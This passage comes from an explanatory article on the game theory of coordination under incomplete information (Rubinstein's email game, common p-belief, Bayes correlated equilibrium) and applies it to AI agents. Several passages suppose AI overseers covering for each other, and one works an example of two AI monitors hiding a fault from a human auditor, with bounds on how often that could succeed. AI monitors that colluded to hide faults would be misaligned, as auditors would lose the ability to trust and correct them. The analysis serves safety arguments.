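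Penta extended the theorem to many games that do not satisfy the richness condition. Games with several moves usually don't, since two strategies that differ only at a point the players never reach earn the same payoff. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, analyses these games without assuming richness and finds that an analyst who relaxes only some of the common-knowledge assumptions can sometimes rule out some rationalizable strategies and still have a prediction that survives small changes in beliefs.

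### Doubt can also produce coordination

The chain above relies on players who are certain of false things about each other. Weinstein and Yildiz show that such false certainty isn't necessary, because the theorem also holds when all the players share a common prior. One of their examples is a mirror image of Rubinstein's game, and a version of it works for the joint project.

Suppose conditions are ideal with probability 0.8 and good with probability 0.2. As before, only Ann observes them, and her computer starts the exchange only if they are good. This time the network loses 60 percent of messages. If Bob has received nothing, he thinks ideal conditions about 87 percent likely, so he gains at least 0.61 on average by joining. If Ann sees good conditions and receives no confirmation, the chance that Bob received nothing, and will therefore join, is 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71. This is above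 the 2/3 she needs, so she joins too. The same step repeats at every number of messages, so joining is the only rationalizable action throughout. If ten messages arrive in both this game and Rubinstein's, Ann and Bob have ten levels of mutual knowledge in each that conditions are good, yet they are certain to join in this game and to stay out in Rubinstein's.

The argument for joining depends on the high loss rate. At a loss rate of 1 percent, Ann would think it only 50.3 percent likely that Bob had received nothing, and the argument would fail at her first decision.

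A more natural example uses a public forecast. Each player privately observes the value of a project with a small error, and both see the same forecast. If the value is θ, joining together pays θ each, joining alone pays θ − 1, and staying out pays 0. At θ = 1/3, these payoffs are one third of those in the joint project in good conditions with c = 2. The private observations are much more accurate than the forecast, but the forecast is a better guide to what the other player will do, because each knows that the other has seen it. By Weinstein and Yildiz's formula, when the errors are very small and both players observe a value close to 1/3, their only rationalizable action is to join if the forecast is above about 0.58 and to stay out if it is below that.

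The theorem implies that nearly every type, in a particular mathematical sense, has only one rationalizable action. It doesn't predict that agents will fail to coordinate. Every type with several rationalizable actions has types close to it with only one, and small further changes in those types' beliefs don't change that action. An analyst who has checked finitely many levels of belief therefore can never rule out that the true type has a single rationalizable action, and can't tell which action it is. Types with several rationalizable actions may still be common in practice.

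### Which predictions survive?

Economists often narrow down the possibilities with a refinement, a rule that selects some rationalizable outcomes over others. One rule selects the equilibrium that is best for everybody, which in the joint project under good conditions means joining. Another selects the risk-dominant action, the one that is best when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. When c = 2, that is staying out. The theorem implies that small changes in beliefs can overturn either prediction. If a rule selects joining, there is a nearby type for which staying out is the only rationalizable action, so the rule has to select staying out for that type. The reverse holds for a rule that selects staying out. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a refinement's prediction holds under all sufficiently small changes in beliefs exactly when it is true of every rationalizable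 action, which means the same prediction could be made without the refinement.

Some predictions still hold. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the only rationalizable action, so slight doubts about payoffs, or about the other player's beliefs, don't change that prediction. In the game where Bob never chooses r and Ann therefore never chooses z, those two predictions also hold, though the theorem doesn't determine which of the remaining actions they will choose.

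Many predictions about AI agents are refinements, which go further than this. One is that highly capable AIs will settle on whatever is best for all of them. Another is that two AI overseers won't cover for each other because covering alone is too risky. If covering and reporting are both rationalizable for the overseers, approximate knowledge of their beliefs isn't enough to support either prediction. In a safety argument, we therefore can't cite Rubinstein's game as evidence that collusion will fail, or assume that shared interests will make it succeed.

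Repeated interaction does not remove the difficulty. Patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain a wide range of outcomes in equilibrium, from full cooperation to none. Weinstein and Yildiz's *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* shows that any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure on its own are the only rationalizable payoffs for some slightly perturbed types, even if those types believe that the payoff structure and the players' patience are common knowledge.

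An analyst who knows how the agents came to have their beliefs can say more. Suppose the analyst considers three possibilities equally likely: common knowledge of good conditions, an exchange like Rubinstein's, and its mirror image. In both exchanges, conditions are good with probability 1/2, and each message has a 1/2 chance of being lost. The chance that conditions are good and at least ten messages arrive is then 1 in 2,048 in either exchange. If the analyst finds that the agents have at least ten levels of mutual knowledge, common knowledge is about 99.9 percent likely, and it makes sense to use whatever refinement suits that case.

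Knowing the starting probabilities can also narrow down which action a small doubt could lead agents to choose. In the mirror-image game, Ann and Bob began by thinking good conditions only 20 percent likely. Weinstein and Yildiz note that if the common prior has to make the stated payoffs very likely, some perturbations still select the risk-dominant action, but none can select the other one. A company that runs both agents and logs every message between them may know the starting probabilities well enough to use these results. For agents from rival companies, it would have to guess them. Another option is to use Bayes correlated equilibrium, which describes what could happen under any information the agents might have.

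### Doubts about rationality

Rubinstein didn't think that people would behave as his argument requires. He wrote that it would be hard to imagine a player holding back if the number on the screen were 17, and suggested that this is because people don't reason by mathematical induction. His argument assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge, and several economists have examined what happens without that assumption.

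In *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, Takamiya and Tanaka (2006) assumed it is common knowledge that the first player takes the safe action when conditions are bad. They showed that two rational players can then coordinate on the risky action only if their mutual knowledge of the payoffs goes to a higher level than their mutual knowledge of rationality. In the joint project, if Ann and Bob know to exactly ten levels that both are rational, at least eleven messages must arrive before both could join. If their rationality is common knowledge, they cannot both join, however many messages arrive.

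In one of Takamiya and Tanaka's examples, the second player has a tiny chance of being an irrational type that always takes the risk. That chance prevents even one level of mutual knowledge of rationality, yet the rational players never take the risk, no matter how many messages arrive.

The size of the doubt matters, and so does how it changes from level to level. *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information* (Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) replaces certainty about rationality with degrees of confidence. Suppose Ann and Bob each give probability p to the other being rational, whatever messages have arrived, and probability p to the other having this same confidence, and so on at every level. When Ann receives no confirmation, the chance that Bob received nothing and is rational is 0.503p. She stays out if this exceeds 1/3, which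 requires p to be above about 0.66. The calculation is the same at every later step. So even if each player thought the other was 30 percent likely to be irrational, the project would still never happen.

The result changes if confidence falls at higher levels. Suppose it is 0.9 at the first level, then 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to zero. The argument still works for Ann with no confirmation, Bob with one message and Ann with one confirmation. It fails for Bob with two messages because he is no longer confident enough that Ann has followed the reasoning that would make her stay out. Both joining and staying out are then rationalizable for him.

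Germano and colleagues proved a general version of both results. The sensitivity that Weinstein and Yildiz found persists if confidence in rationality stays high enough at every level, and disappears if confidence falls to zero, however slowly. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, similarly found that some refinements do survive small changes in beliefs if players may doubt that others can reason without limit.

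## When does coordination survive such doubts?

Rubinstein's unravelling argument starts with an agent who thinks it slightly more likely than not that it would be joining alone. How much that agent would lose therefore matters. Take the joint project again, with good conditions 20 percent of the time and computers that confirm every message until one goes missing. Let ε be the chance that the network loses a message, and suppose Bob joins if he has received at least one. If Ann sees good conditions but gets no confirmation, she gives probability (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) to Bob having her message. She is willing to join if that is at least c/(1 + c), and the condition simplifies:

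(1 − ε)/(2 − ε) ≥ c/(1 + c) exactly when c ≤ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.01, the limit on c is 0.99. At c = 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which Ann joins whenever conditions are good and Bob joins whenever he has a message, so the project succeeds in 99 percent of the cases where conditions are good. Above the limit, as at c = 2, the unravelling continues until no equilibrium includes joining. Both players always staying out is an equilibrium at all of these values of c, so agents may fail to coordinate even below the limit.

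### One message without a reply

Morris and Shin show that agents can coordinate despite a high penalty for joining alone if they communicate differently. Suppose Ann's computer sends one message when conditions are good, and Bob's computer never replies. The network still loses one message in 100. Since Ann expects no reply, she remains 99 percent sure that Bob received the message. With c = 2, her expected payoff from joining is 0.99 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, provided Bob joins when he receives the message. If he receives it, he is certain that conditions are good and that Ann will join. The project again succeeds in 99 percent of the cases where conditions are good. At c = 2, this would work with any loss rate up to one in three.

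Endless confirmations undermine coordination because each one leaves its sender to interpret the silence if no reply comes. A fixed number of confirmations does much less harm. Suppose the computers stop after N messages and the agents join only if all N arrive. Whoever sends the last message expects no answer and is 99 percent sure that it arrived, so with c = 2 this is an equilibrium. Coordination then succeeds with probability 0.99 to the power N, which is 0.98 for a message and one confirmation, 0.90 for ten messages and 0.37 for a hundred.

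A developer could restore coordination by hiding the confirmations from both agents. An agreement between the agents to ignore them would not be enough, because it isn't binding.

Other kinds of information can harm coordination as much as endless confirmations do. Morris and Shin cite work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which each player privately observes the payoffs with a little noise, and coordination unravels in the same way. Two agents that separately estimate whether a plan will work could be in this position without exchanging any messages.

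### Common p-belief

These message systems differ in common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge that requires only a probability of at least p at each level of belief. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, connected it to equilibrium play.

We can check all these levels at once by finding an event F such that, whenever F happens, everyone gives probability at least p both to F and to the fact in question. With a single message, F can be the event that conditions are good and the message arrives. Whenever F happens, Bob is certain of it and Ann gives it probability 0.99, so good conditions are common 0.99-belief. The probability therefore stays at 0.99 or higher at every level, rather than being multiplied by another 0.99 each time.

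When there is no limit on confirmations, good conditions are never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Take p = 2/3. Once the first message arrives, both agents believe with probability at least 2/3 that conditions are good. But Ann needs a confirmation before she believes, with at least that probability, that Bob believes this too, and each further level of belief about the other's beliefs requires one more message. The exchange always stops before every level is satisfied.

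In the joint project, the agents can join in equilibrium if and only if good conditions are sometimes common p-belief for p = c/(1 + c). When that requirement is met, the agents can join only in the cases where good conditions are common p-belief, and each will be confident enough that the other is joining. Conversely, if the agents join in some equilibrium, then whenever conditions are good and both are willing to join, each gives that event a probability of at least p, so good conditions are common p-belief.

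| Message system, 1 percent loss | Highest p reached | Highest c that allows joining | Best success rate in good conditions at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless confirmations | 0.497 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Ten messages, then stop | 0.99 | 99 | 0.90 |
| One message, no reply | 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 |

Monderer and Samet's general result covers games with finitely many players and actions. If a game has an equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs in which each player would do strictly worse by switching, then there is some p below 1 such that the players can still follow that equilibrium whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. How high p must be depends on the game.

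*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) proves that equilibrium outcomes change continuously across all games only if information structures count as close when, with high probability, the players have approximate common knowledge that their higher-order beliefs are close. *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* (Kambhampati, 2025) proves that two older definitions of closeness, from 1996 and 1998, agree. By such measures, the agents in Rubinstein's exchange are still far from common knowledge after a hundred messages, but a single message that nobody answers brings them close to it.

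The restriction to finitely many actions is important. In an example from Morris and Shin, two friends choose where to meet along a street. Both prefer the open-air bar at one end if the weather is dry and the restaurant at the other end if it is wet, but each also loses the square of the distance between them. One sees the weather and the other sees a forecast that is wrong 1 percent of the time. When it is dry, the first friend should stand slightly towards the restaurant, in case the forecast was wrong. The second should then move towards the middle too, and each adjustment shrinks the gap between their dry-weather and wet-weather spots by 2 percent. Only a gap of zero is stable, so in equilibrium they ignore the weather, even though it is common 0.99-belief. If they could choose only the bar or the restaurant, they could still use the forecast. Agents that negotiate over a price or a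 share of resources choose from a continuous range, so their situation is closer to the street example.

### When the analyst doesn't know who knows what

An outside analyst will often not know how the agents communicate. In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, Kajii and Morris (1997) call an equilibrium robust if an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour exists under every information structure in which the stated payoffs are almost certainly correct. In a two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one is robust. For the joint project in good conditions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is joining when c is below 1 and staying out when c is above 1.

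*Robustness to Incomplete Information* (Oyama, 2023) gives an explicit bound for this guarantee. Suppose c = 0.5, so each agent needs to be only 1/3 confident that the other will join. If there is a probability of 1 − δ that both agents know conditions are good, then good conditions are common 1/3-belief with probability at least 1 − 2δ. So if both agents know this 99 percent of the time, they have an equilibrium in which they both join at least 98 percent of the time. This holds regardless of what else they know or how they learned it, provided they share a common prior.

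There is no such guarantee at c = 2. Even if conditions are good 99 percent of the time and the network loses only one message in 1,000, endless confirmations prevent the project from happening. The guarantee also doesn't cover the original joint project, in which conditions are good only 20 percent of the time. Agents can still join that project at c = 0.5 because the network is reliable. If it lost 60 percent of messages, the limit 1 − ε would drop to 0.4, below c, and they would not join.

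Coordination is easier for agents that share their losses. Morris and Shin consider a version in which a player who stays out also pays the cost when the other joins alone. With c = 2, joining is then worthwhile at a confidence of only 2/5. Ann's confidence is 0.497, so the agents can coordinate even with endless confirmations. Two agents trained to maximise the same score may face this version of the game, if the training has really given them the same objective.

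### Larger groups

The robustness result extends to groups. Each agent has a threshold, which is the lowest probability of everyone else playing their part at which that agent is always willing to play its own. Kajii and Morris proved that the equilibrium is robust if these thresholds add up to less than 1.

Suppose the joint project needs all of n agents, and joining costs c if anyone stays out. Each agent must give probability at least c/(1 + c) to all the others joining, so the condition is

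n × c/(1 + c) < 1, which simplifies to c < 1/(n − 1).

The limit is 1 for two agents, as before, 1/9 (about 0.11) for ten, and about 0.01 for a hundred. Kajii and Morris show how to construct information structures, at or above the limit, in which good conditions are almost certain but never common p-belief at the level the agents need, so nobody joins.

This suggests that when failure brings large losses, it is hard to guarantee a scheme that needs every member of a large group to take part. If ten AI monitors could hide a fault only by all keeping quiet, and each would lose as much from exposure as it would gain from success, they would be far above the limit. But the limit allows for the worst possible information structure, and a simple broadcast does much better. If Ann sends one message to each of nine others and nobody replies, all nine messages arrive with probability 0.91, which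 supports joining for c up to about 10. With c = 2, a broadcast works for up to 41 agents. These results assume that the network loses each message independently. If the messages all arrive or all fail together, as they might for copies that read a shared log, group size makes no difference.

### Agents that reason only a few steps

Coordination can also survive when agents don't follow the unravelling argument to its end. Strzalecki (2014) studied this in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, using Rubinstein's game with the joint project's payoffs at c = 2. A level-0 agent doesn't reason about the other agent and, in the main version, always joins. Higher-level agents choose their best response to what they expect the other agent to do, but each believes the other reasons less deeply than it does.

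A level-1 Bob who has received no message stays out, because conditions are probably bad. A level-2 Ann who sees good conditions but receives no confirmation expects a level-0 Bob to join regardless and a level-1 Bob to join only if he received her message. With a 1 percent loss rate, she joins if she thinks there is at least a 34 percent chance that Bob is level 0, and the unravelling stops there. If she thinks the chance is lower, she stays out, and a level-3 Bob who has received one message faces a similar choice.

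Strzalecki proved that if deeper reasoners keep assigning enough probability to opponents well below their own level, there is a number of messages after which every agent joins, however deeply it reasons. This holds even if some agents reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know what share they are. But the result requires level-0 agents who are inclined to join; if they stay out, there is an equilibrium in which everyone else does too. If each agent instead believes that the other is exactly one level below it, no number of messages is enough to make agents of every level join.

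In a laboratory version of the game with a cap on messages, people at first coordinated after a few messages. As they repeated the game, they required more and more messages, until coordination became impossible. More capable agents could also do worse at this game if they reason further and expect others to do the same. How far language models reason in such situations needs to be tested.

### Protocols that use chance

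Computer scientists study a harsher version of the problem, called coordinated attack, in which an adversary chooses which messages are lost. No deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement, but a randomised one can make disagreement unlikely. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses a protocol by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch that runs for R rounds.

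One of the participating programs, called processes, picks a secret number between 1 and R at random and attaches it to its messages. Every process also tracks its own level. It reaches level 1 when it has received every other process's starting information, level 2 when it has received confirmation that all the others have reached level 1, and so on. After the last round, a process acts only if it has the secret number, has confirmed that every process started with a favourable signal, and has reached a level at least as high as the number. The processes' final levels differ by at most one, so they can disagree only if the number equals the higher level, which happens with probability at most 1/R.

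Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no protocol can do better. A process must not act if no messages arrive, and must act if all of them do. Their proof moves from the first case to the second through R small changes to the set of messages that arrive. Each change can raise a process's probability of acting by at most the permitted probability of disagreement. Since the probability of acting must rise from 0 to 1 over R changes, the permitted probability of disagreement must be at least 1/R.

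Reducing the risk of disagreement to 1 percent takes 100 rounds, though a single message achieves the same when losses are random and occur 1 percent of the time. The adversary must also not see the secret number, and the processes must follow the protocol even when it is against their interests. An agent whose level equals the secret number knows that another may be one level short, so with c = 2 it might prefer to stay out, and the unravelling could start again. The protocol is therefore better suited to programs controlled by one developer than to agents that each pursue their own payoff.

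### Messages with uncertain delivery times

If every message arrives but nobody knows exactly when, people can never gain common knowledge in the usual sense, because they would all have to gain it at the same instant. By that standard, the people in a video call never have common knowledge of what anyone said. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, propose a definition that does not require everyone to gain it at once. Under this definition, a message is common knowledge between Ann and Bob if Ann knows when she sends it that Bob will know of it when he receives it, Bob knows when he receives it that Ann knew this when she sent it, and so on.

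In one example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions are favourable and sends the other a messenger, who is certain to arrive within two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, but the attack succeeds if the first starts preparing when he sends the messenger and the second starts when the messenger arrives.

This solution requires guaranteed delivery. Gonczarowski and Moses say that common knowledge does not arise in Rubinstein's game even under their definition, although they give a version based on common p-belief for cases where errors do limited harm. The generals also have time to spare before their deadline. In Morris and Shin's timing example, the content of the message is also common knowledge under Gonczarowski and Moses's definition, yet neither player ever starts, because any time spent working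 alone is a loss.

### Does common knowledge matter at all?

A sceptic might object that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, because it requires certainty at every level and nobody can be completely certain that a message arrived or was understood. *Common knowledge revisited* presents this as a paradox, since common knowledge appears both necessary for everyday coordination and unattainable in practice. The sceptic would conclude that coordination doesn't depend on common knowledge, and that a theory in which message receipts stop two friends from meeting for dinner must be wrong about rationality.

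The single-message example supports the claim that agents can coordinate without strict common knowledge. But replacing common knowledge with common p-belief doesn't remove the difficulty, because some ways of communicating never produce common p-belief at the level the agents need. Real agents also lack common knowledge of one another's rationality, but Germano and colleagues found that the unravelling can survive considerable doubt about rationality if that doubt doesn't grow at higher levels.

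The dinner example is less of a problem for the theory than it looks. If waiting alone at a restaurant is a smaller loss than a good evening together is a gain, then c is below 1, and with a reliable enough network the friends have an equilibrium in which they meet, even with receipts. Receipts become a serious obstacle when the loss from turning up alone is greater than the gain from meeting.

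## What can be predicted without knowing what the agents know?

With c = 2, whether Ann and Bob can complete the joint project depends on how their computers exchange messages. To predict what they will do, an analyst has to know how the messages are exchanged and what else each of them has learned. *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) notes that such information is very hard to observe because it is in the agents' minds. Even a developer who logs every message between two AI agents may not know what each agent inferred from the messages.

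The economists Bergemann and Morris ask which outcomes could arise in equilibrium under any information the agents might have. The answer is a range instead of a single prediction, but it requires no guesses about higher-order beliefs. The range is also often easier to calculate than the equilibria under one information structure.

### Obedience

Suppose a mediator knows the conditions and privately recommends an action to each agent, following a rule that both agents know. Ann hears only her own recommendation, but she can infer something from it about the conditions and about what Bob has heard. She follows it if no other action would earn her more, assuming that Bob follows his. If both agents would follow every recommendation, the resulting combination of conditions and actions is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The mediator is only a device for the calculation, and the agents don't need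 to have one.

To state this exactly, let θ be the state of the world, t the signals that the analyst knows the agents receive, and a their actions. The common prior gives each combination of state and signals a probability π(θ, t). A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution ψ(θ, t, a) that agrees with this prior, so that adding up ψ(θ, t, a) over all actions gives π(θ, t), and that satisfies an obedience constraint. For every agent i, signal tᵢ, recommended action aᵢ and alternative a′ᵢ,

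Σ ψ(θ, t, a) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over all states and the other agents' signals and actions. The bracketed term is what agent i gains by obeying instead of switching to a′ᵢ, so the constraint requires that gain to be at least zero on average.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, proved that these distributions are exactly the ones that can arise in a Bayes Nash equilibrium when the agents have the known signals and possibly others as well. (A Bayes Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's action depends on its own signals.)

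One direction of the proof starts with any extra signals and any equilibrium. Ann may join after several signals, and joining is a best response after each. Joining is therefore also best on average across them, so she would still join if she knew only that this was one of the cases in which she joins, as the obedience constraint requires. The other direction starts with a distribution that satisfies obedience and uses the recommendations as the extra signals. Following her recommendation is then a best response for Ann if Bob follows his, and vice versa, so following the recommendations is an equilibrium that produces the original distribution.

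The constraints are all linear in the probabilities, so a computer can quickly find the highest or lowest possible probability of any outcome by linear programming, a standard method.

### How often can both agents join?

Suppose the analyst knows that conditions are good with probability 0.2 and that c = 2, but knows nothing about what Ann and Bob observe. Let g be the probability that conditions are good and both join, and b the probability that conditions are bad and both join. Joining gains Ann 1 in the first case and loses her 2 in the second. She also loses 2 whenever she joins alone. Since staying out pays 0, she obeys a recommendation to join only if her gains cover her losses, which requires

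g − 2b ≥ 0, so b ≤ g/2 ≤ 0.2/2 = 0.1.

Both agents therefore join in bad conditions with probability at most 0.1, and join at all with probability at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

A single light that both agents can see is enough to reach this ceiling. It is green whenever conditions are good and in one-eighth of the cases where they are bad, and red otherwise. It is therefore green with probability 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3, and when it is green, conditions are good with probability 2/3. If both agents join on green, each expects 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, so neither gains by staying out. If the light were green in any more of the bad cases, they would stop joining.

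The lower limit is 0, because the agents have an equilibrium in which nobody joins, whatever they know.

For other values of c, the ceiling is 0.2 × (1 + 1/c), capped at 1. It is 0.6 when c = 0.5 and 1 when c is 0.25 or less. The ceiling is the same for a project that needs all n agents, since the argument uses only one agent's obedience.

An analyst who knows something about the agents' information can lower the ceiling. If both agents are known to observe conditions, they never join in bad ones, so the ceiling is 0.2. The ceiling is the same if only one is known to observe them, because in bad conditions the other could then only join alone. The table also covers the case where both agents see the result of the same test, which is equally likely to be correct in good and bad conditions.

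| What the analyst knows | Highest probability that both join |
|---|---|
| c = 2, nothing about their information | 0.30 |
| c = 2, both see a test that is 80 percent accurate | 0.30 |
| c = 2, both see a test that is 90 percent accurate | 0.29 |
| c = 2, both see a test that is 95 percent accurate | 0.245 |
| c = 2, both observe conditions | 0.20 |
| c = 0.5, nothing about their information | 0.60 |

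With the 95 percent accurate test, the probability that conditions are good and the result is positive is 0.19, and the probability that conditions are bad and the result is positive is 0.04. The agents may therefore join after every positive result. The probability of good conditions and a negative result is 0.01, which allows the agents to join after a negative result in bad conditions with probability at most 0.005. The total probability that they join in bad conditions is therefore at most 0.045. The 80 percent test changes nothing because a positive result makes good conditions only 50 percent likely, and agents with no other information would stay out whatever the result. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) found the same pattern for a firm deciding whether to invest. A signal that was right 60 percent of the time left the range of outcomes unchanged, and more accurate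 signals narrowed it.

With separate signals, at least one agent can join in bad conditions more often than with a shared light. Suppose that, in bad conditions, only Ann sees a green light in one-eighth of cases, and only Bob sees one in a different eighth. An agent that sees green still faces the same odds as before, so it still joins. The two now never both join in bad conditions, but at least one of them does with probability 0.2, twice as often as before. If one agent acting alone could cause harm, the relevant ceiling is 0.4 instead of 0.3.

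### What a ceiling can support

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem implies that a safety argument that predicts which of several rationalizable actions the agents will take can fail because of a belief nobody thought to check. The ceiling holds for every belief the agents could have formed from the common prior, so learning more about what they know cannot invalidate it.

For example, suppose two AI monitors can hide a fault from a human auditor, who skips 20 percent of cases. Hiding works only if both monitors keep quiet and the auditor skips the case. If the monitors' payoffs match those of the joint project at c = 2, they will hide faults together in at most 30 percent of cases, even if they have a secret channel or can partly predict the auditor. A developer could lower this ceiling by auditing more or raising the penalty c. The ceiling would fall to 7.5 percent if the auditor skipped only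 5 percent of cases, or to 22.5 percent if the auditor still skipped 20 percent but the penalty rose to 8.

Much of this protection comes from the audits alone. Hiding can't succeed in more than 20 percent of cases because the auditor checks the rest, which is clear without game theory. Obedience also limits failed attempts, which matters when even a detected attempt does damage. If the monitors knew nothing about which cases the auditor would skip, they would never hide a fault. The ceiling is useful when the developer can't be sure that they know nothing.

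The same calculation does not guarantee that agents will work together when people want them to, since the lower limit is 0. A developer who wants a guarantee has to consider every equilibrium possible under its instructions, including the worst. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each have a target action. One of them, picked at random, is worse off if it misses its target, whatever the other does. The other wants to hit its own target if the first agent does and to miss it otherwise. If a designer tells each agent only its target, neither knows which role it has, and there is a second equilibrium in which both miss. If the designer also tells them their roles, the only equilibrium is for both to hit their targets. Whitmeyer proved that, when agents are uncertain about the state, recommendations alone are always enough only if the designer assumes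 that the agents will play the equilibrium it prefers.

Extra information can sometimes guarantee that agents join. Bergemann and Morris (2019) describe a game that amounts to the joint project in good conditions, except that in a small share of cases Ann gains by joining even if she joins alone. Ann knows when this is so, but Bob doesn't. If the share is 1 percent, a designer who chooses what else the two agents learn can make them both join, even in the worst equilibrium, in close to 2 percent of cases when c = 2 and in every case when c = 0.5. The designer uses a chain of signals that starts from Ann's certainty in the rare case, like the chain in the mirror image of Rubinstein's game.

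### Working backwards from behaviour

An analyst who knows how the agents behave but not their payoffs can use the same constraints to bound the payoffs. Suppose conditions are good 20 percent of the time, and Ann and Bob both join in 60 percent of rounds and both stay out in the rest. The ceiling 0.2 × (1 + 1/c) must be at least 0.6, so the cost c can't be more than 0.5. Any value from 0 to 0.5 is possible, because staying out together is an equilibrium at every cost.

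*Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis, 2018) used this approach to estimate how much bidders valued what they bid on. Auction records contain bids but rarely show what bidders knew about one another, and different assumptions about that lead to different estimates. A linear program checks, for each possible distribution of values, whether there is some information that would have led bidders in equilibrium to make the recorded bids, and every distribution that passes remains possible.

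The method still works if the bidders had different information or played different equilibria in different auctions, because any mixture of Bayes correlated equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Tamer and colleagues applied it to bids for offshore oil leases in the United States. They also showed how to calculate the highest and lowest revenue that new auction rules could bring, again without knowing the bidders' information. In the joint project, if a developer added a fine of 1.5 for joining unsuccessfully, the cost would be at least 1.5, so both agents would join in at most a third of rounds, down from 60 percent.

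Behaviour can also show that agents lack some information. If either Ann or Bob observed conditions, they could both join in at most 20 percent of rounds, so if they both join in 25 percent, neither observes conditions. Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2026), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, built a statistical test on this principle and applied it to 1,810 airline markets in the United States in early 2019. They tested whether an airline with a hub at one end of a route knows everything that affects its rivals' profits there, while the rivals know only about their own. They rejected this hypothesis in 2 of 16 types of market under a strict correction for multiple testing, and in 7 under a less strict one. All the rejections were in large markets or ones where the hub airline had a strong presence.

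A similar test could challenge a safety argument that assumes agents know when they are being watched. It couldn't confirm the assumption, because agents that join in fewer than 20 percent of rounds may or may not be observing conditions.

### When the analyst's model is nearly right

An analyst who knows a good deal about the agents' information may want a sharper prediction than the full range, but then needs to know which predictions still hold if the model is slightly wrong. Kajii and Morris's robustness results cover a model in which the agents know the payoffs. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extends these results to models in which the agents are uncertain about the payoffs.

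The first example is a game in which a small doubt improves coordination. Ann and Bob each choose left or right. There are two equally likely states, and neither agent has any information about which is the true one. In one state, each earns 1 if they choose the same side, and in the other, each earns 1 if they choose different sides. Otherwise they earn nothing. Each agent's expected payoff is 1/2 whatever the two choose, so every pair of choices is an equilibrium.

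A variant of this game adds a very unlikely third state, in which Ann does best by choosing left whatever Bob does, and Bob does best by choosing the opposite side to hers. A random number determines the state. 0 gives the third state, odd numbers give the state in which they should match, and other even numbers give the state in which they should differ. Each number is slightly less likely than the one before. Ann can recognise 0 but can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, while Bob can't tell 0 from 1 or 2 from 3, and so on.

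When the number is 0, Ann chooses left. If Bob knows that the number is 0 or 1, he thinks 0 slightly more likely, so he chooses right. If Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, she thinks 1 slightly more likely. If it is 1, Bob has chosen right and she should match him, so she chooses right too. The argument continues this way for every number. In the only equilibrium, Ann and Bob always match or differ as they should, and each earns 1 every time, even though each still thinks the two main states almost equally likely.

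No Bayes Nash equilibrium of the original model resembles this outcome, so the analyst's usual predictions would all be wrong. A mediator could still produce it by recommending left or right to each agent at random, with matching recommendations in one state and different ones in the other. Neither agent could learn anything about the state from its own recommendation alone. Morris and Ui call a Bayes correlated equilibrium belief-invariant if an agent learns nothing new from its own recommendation about the state or the other agents' types. They call such an equilibrium robust if every game with nearly the same beliefs has a belief-invariant equilibrium close to it.

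Their main theorem gives a sufficient condition for robustness in terms of a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff when only that agent changes its action. In the joint project under good conditions, one such function equals 1 if both join, c if both stay out, and 0 if only one joins. The equilibria that maximise the expected value of a potential are robust as a set. In some games, including the joint project, joining is at least as attractive when the other agent joins as when it stays out. If an ordinary Bayes Nash equilibrium is the only one that maximises the potential in such a game, it is robust too.

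Suppose both agents see a positive test result, after which conditions are good with probability r. Joining together is an equilibrium if r is at least c/(1 + c), but it meets Morris and Ui's condition for robustness only if r is above 2c/(1 + c), the threshold above which joining is risk-dominant. With c = 0.5, the two thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3. After a positive result from the 90 percent test, good conditions are 69 percent likely, so joining is robust. After a positive result from the 80 percent test, they are 50 percent likely, so joining is still an equilibrium, but staying out is the robust choice.

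*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* also uses belief-invariant equilibria. By the last section's standard of closeness, every information structure has a simple one as close to it as one likes. In a simple structure, each agent has finitely many types, and no two of an agent's types assign the same probabilities to the state. An analyst looking for the best or worst outcome can therefore search only simple structures and get as close to that outcome as necessary. The green and red light is a simple structure that gives each agent two types, one that thinks good conditions are 2/3 likely and one that is certain conditions are bad.

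### When the assumptions fail

Bayes correlated equilibrium still assumes that the analyst knows the payoffs, that the agents share a correct prior, and that they obey. The table shows how the 0.3 ceiling in the joint project changes if one of these assumptions fails and the analyst has no other information.

| What is different | Highest probability that both join |
|---|---|
| Nothing (c = 2) | 0.30 |
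| The cost may be as low as 0.5 | 0.60 |
| The cost may be 0.25 or less | 1 |
| The agents both start out thinking good conditions 40 percent likely | 0.47 |
| The agents may have any beliefs about conditions | 1 |
| The agents accept an average loss of 0.1 when they join | 0.32 |
| A fault makes both join in a random 10 percent of cases | 0.37 |

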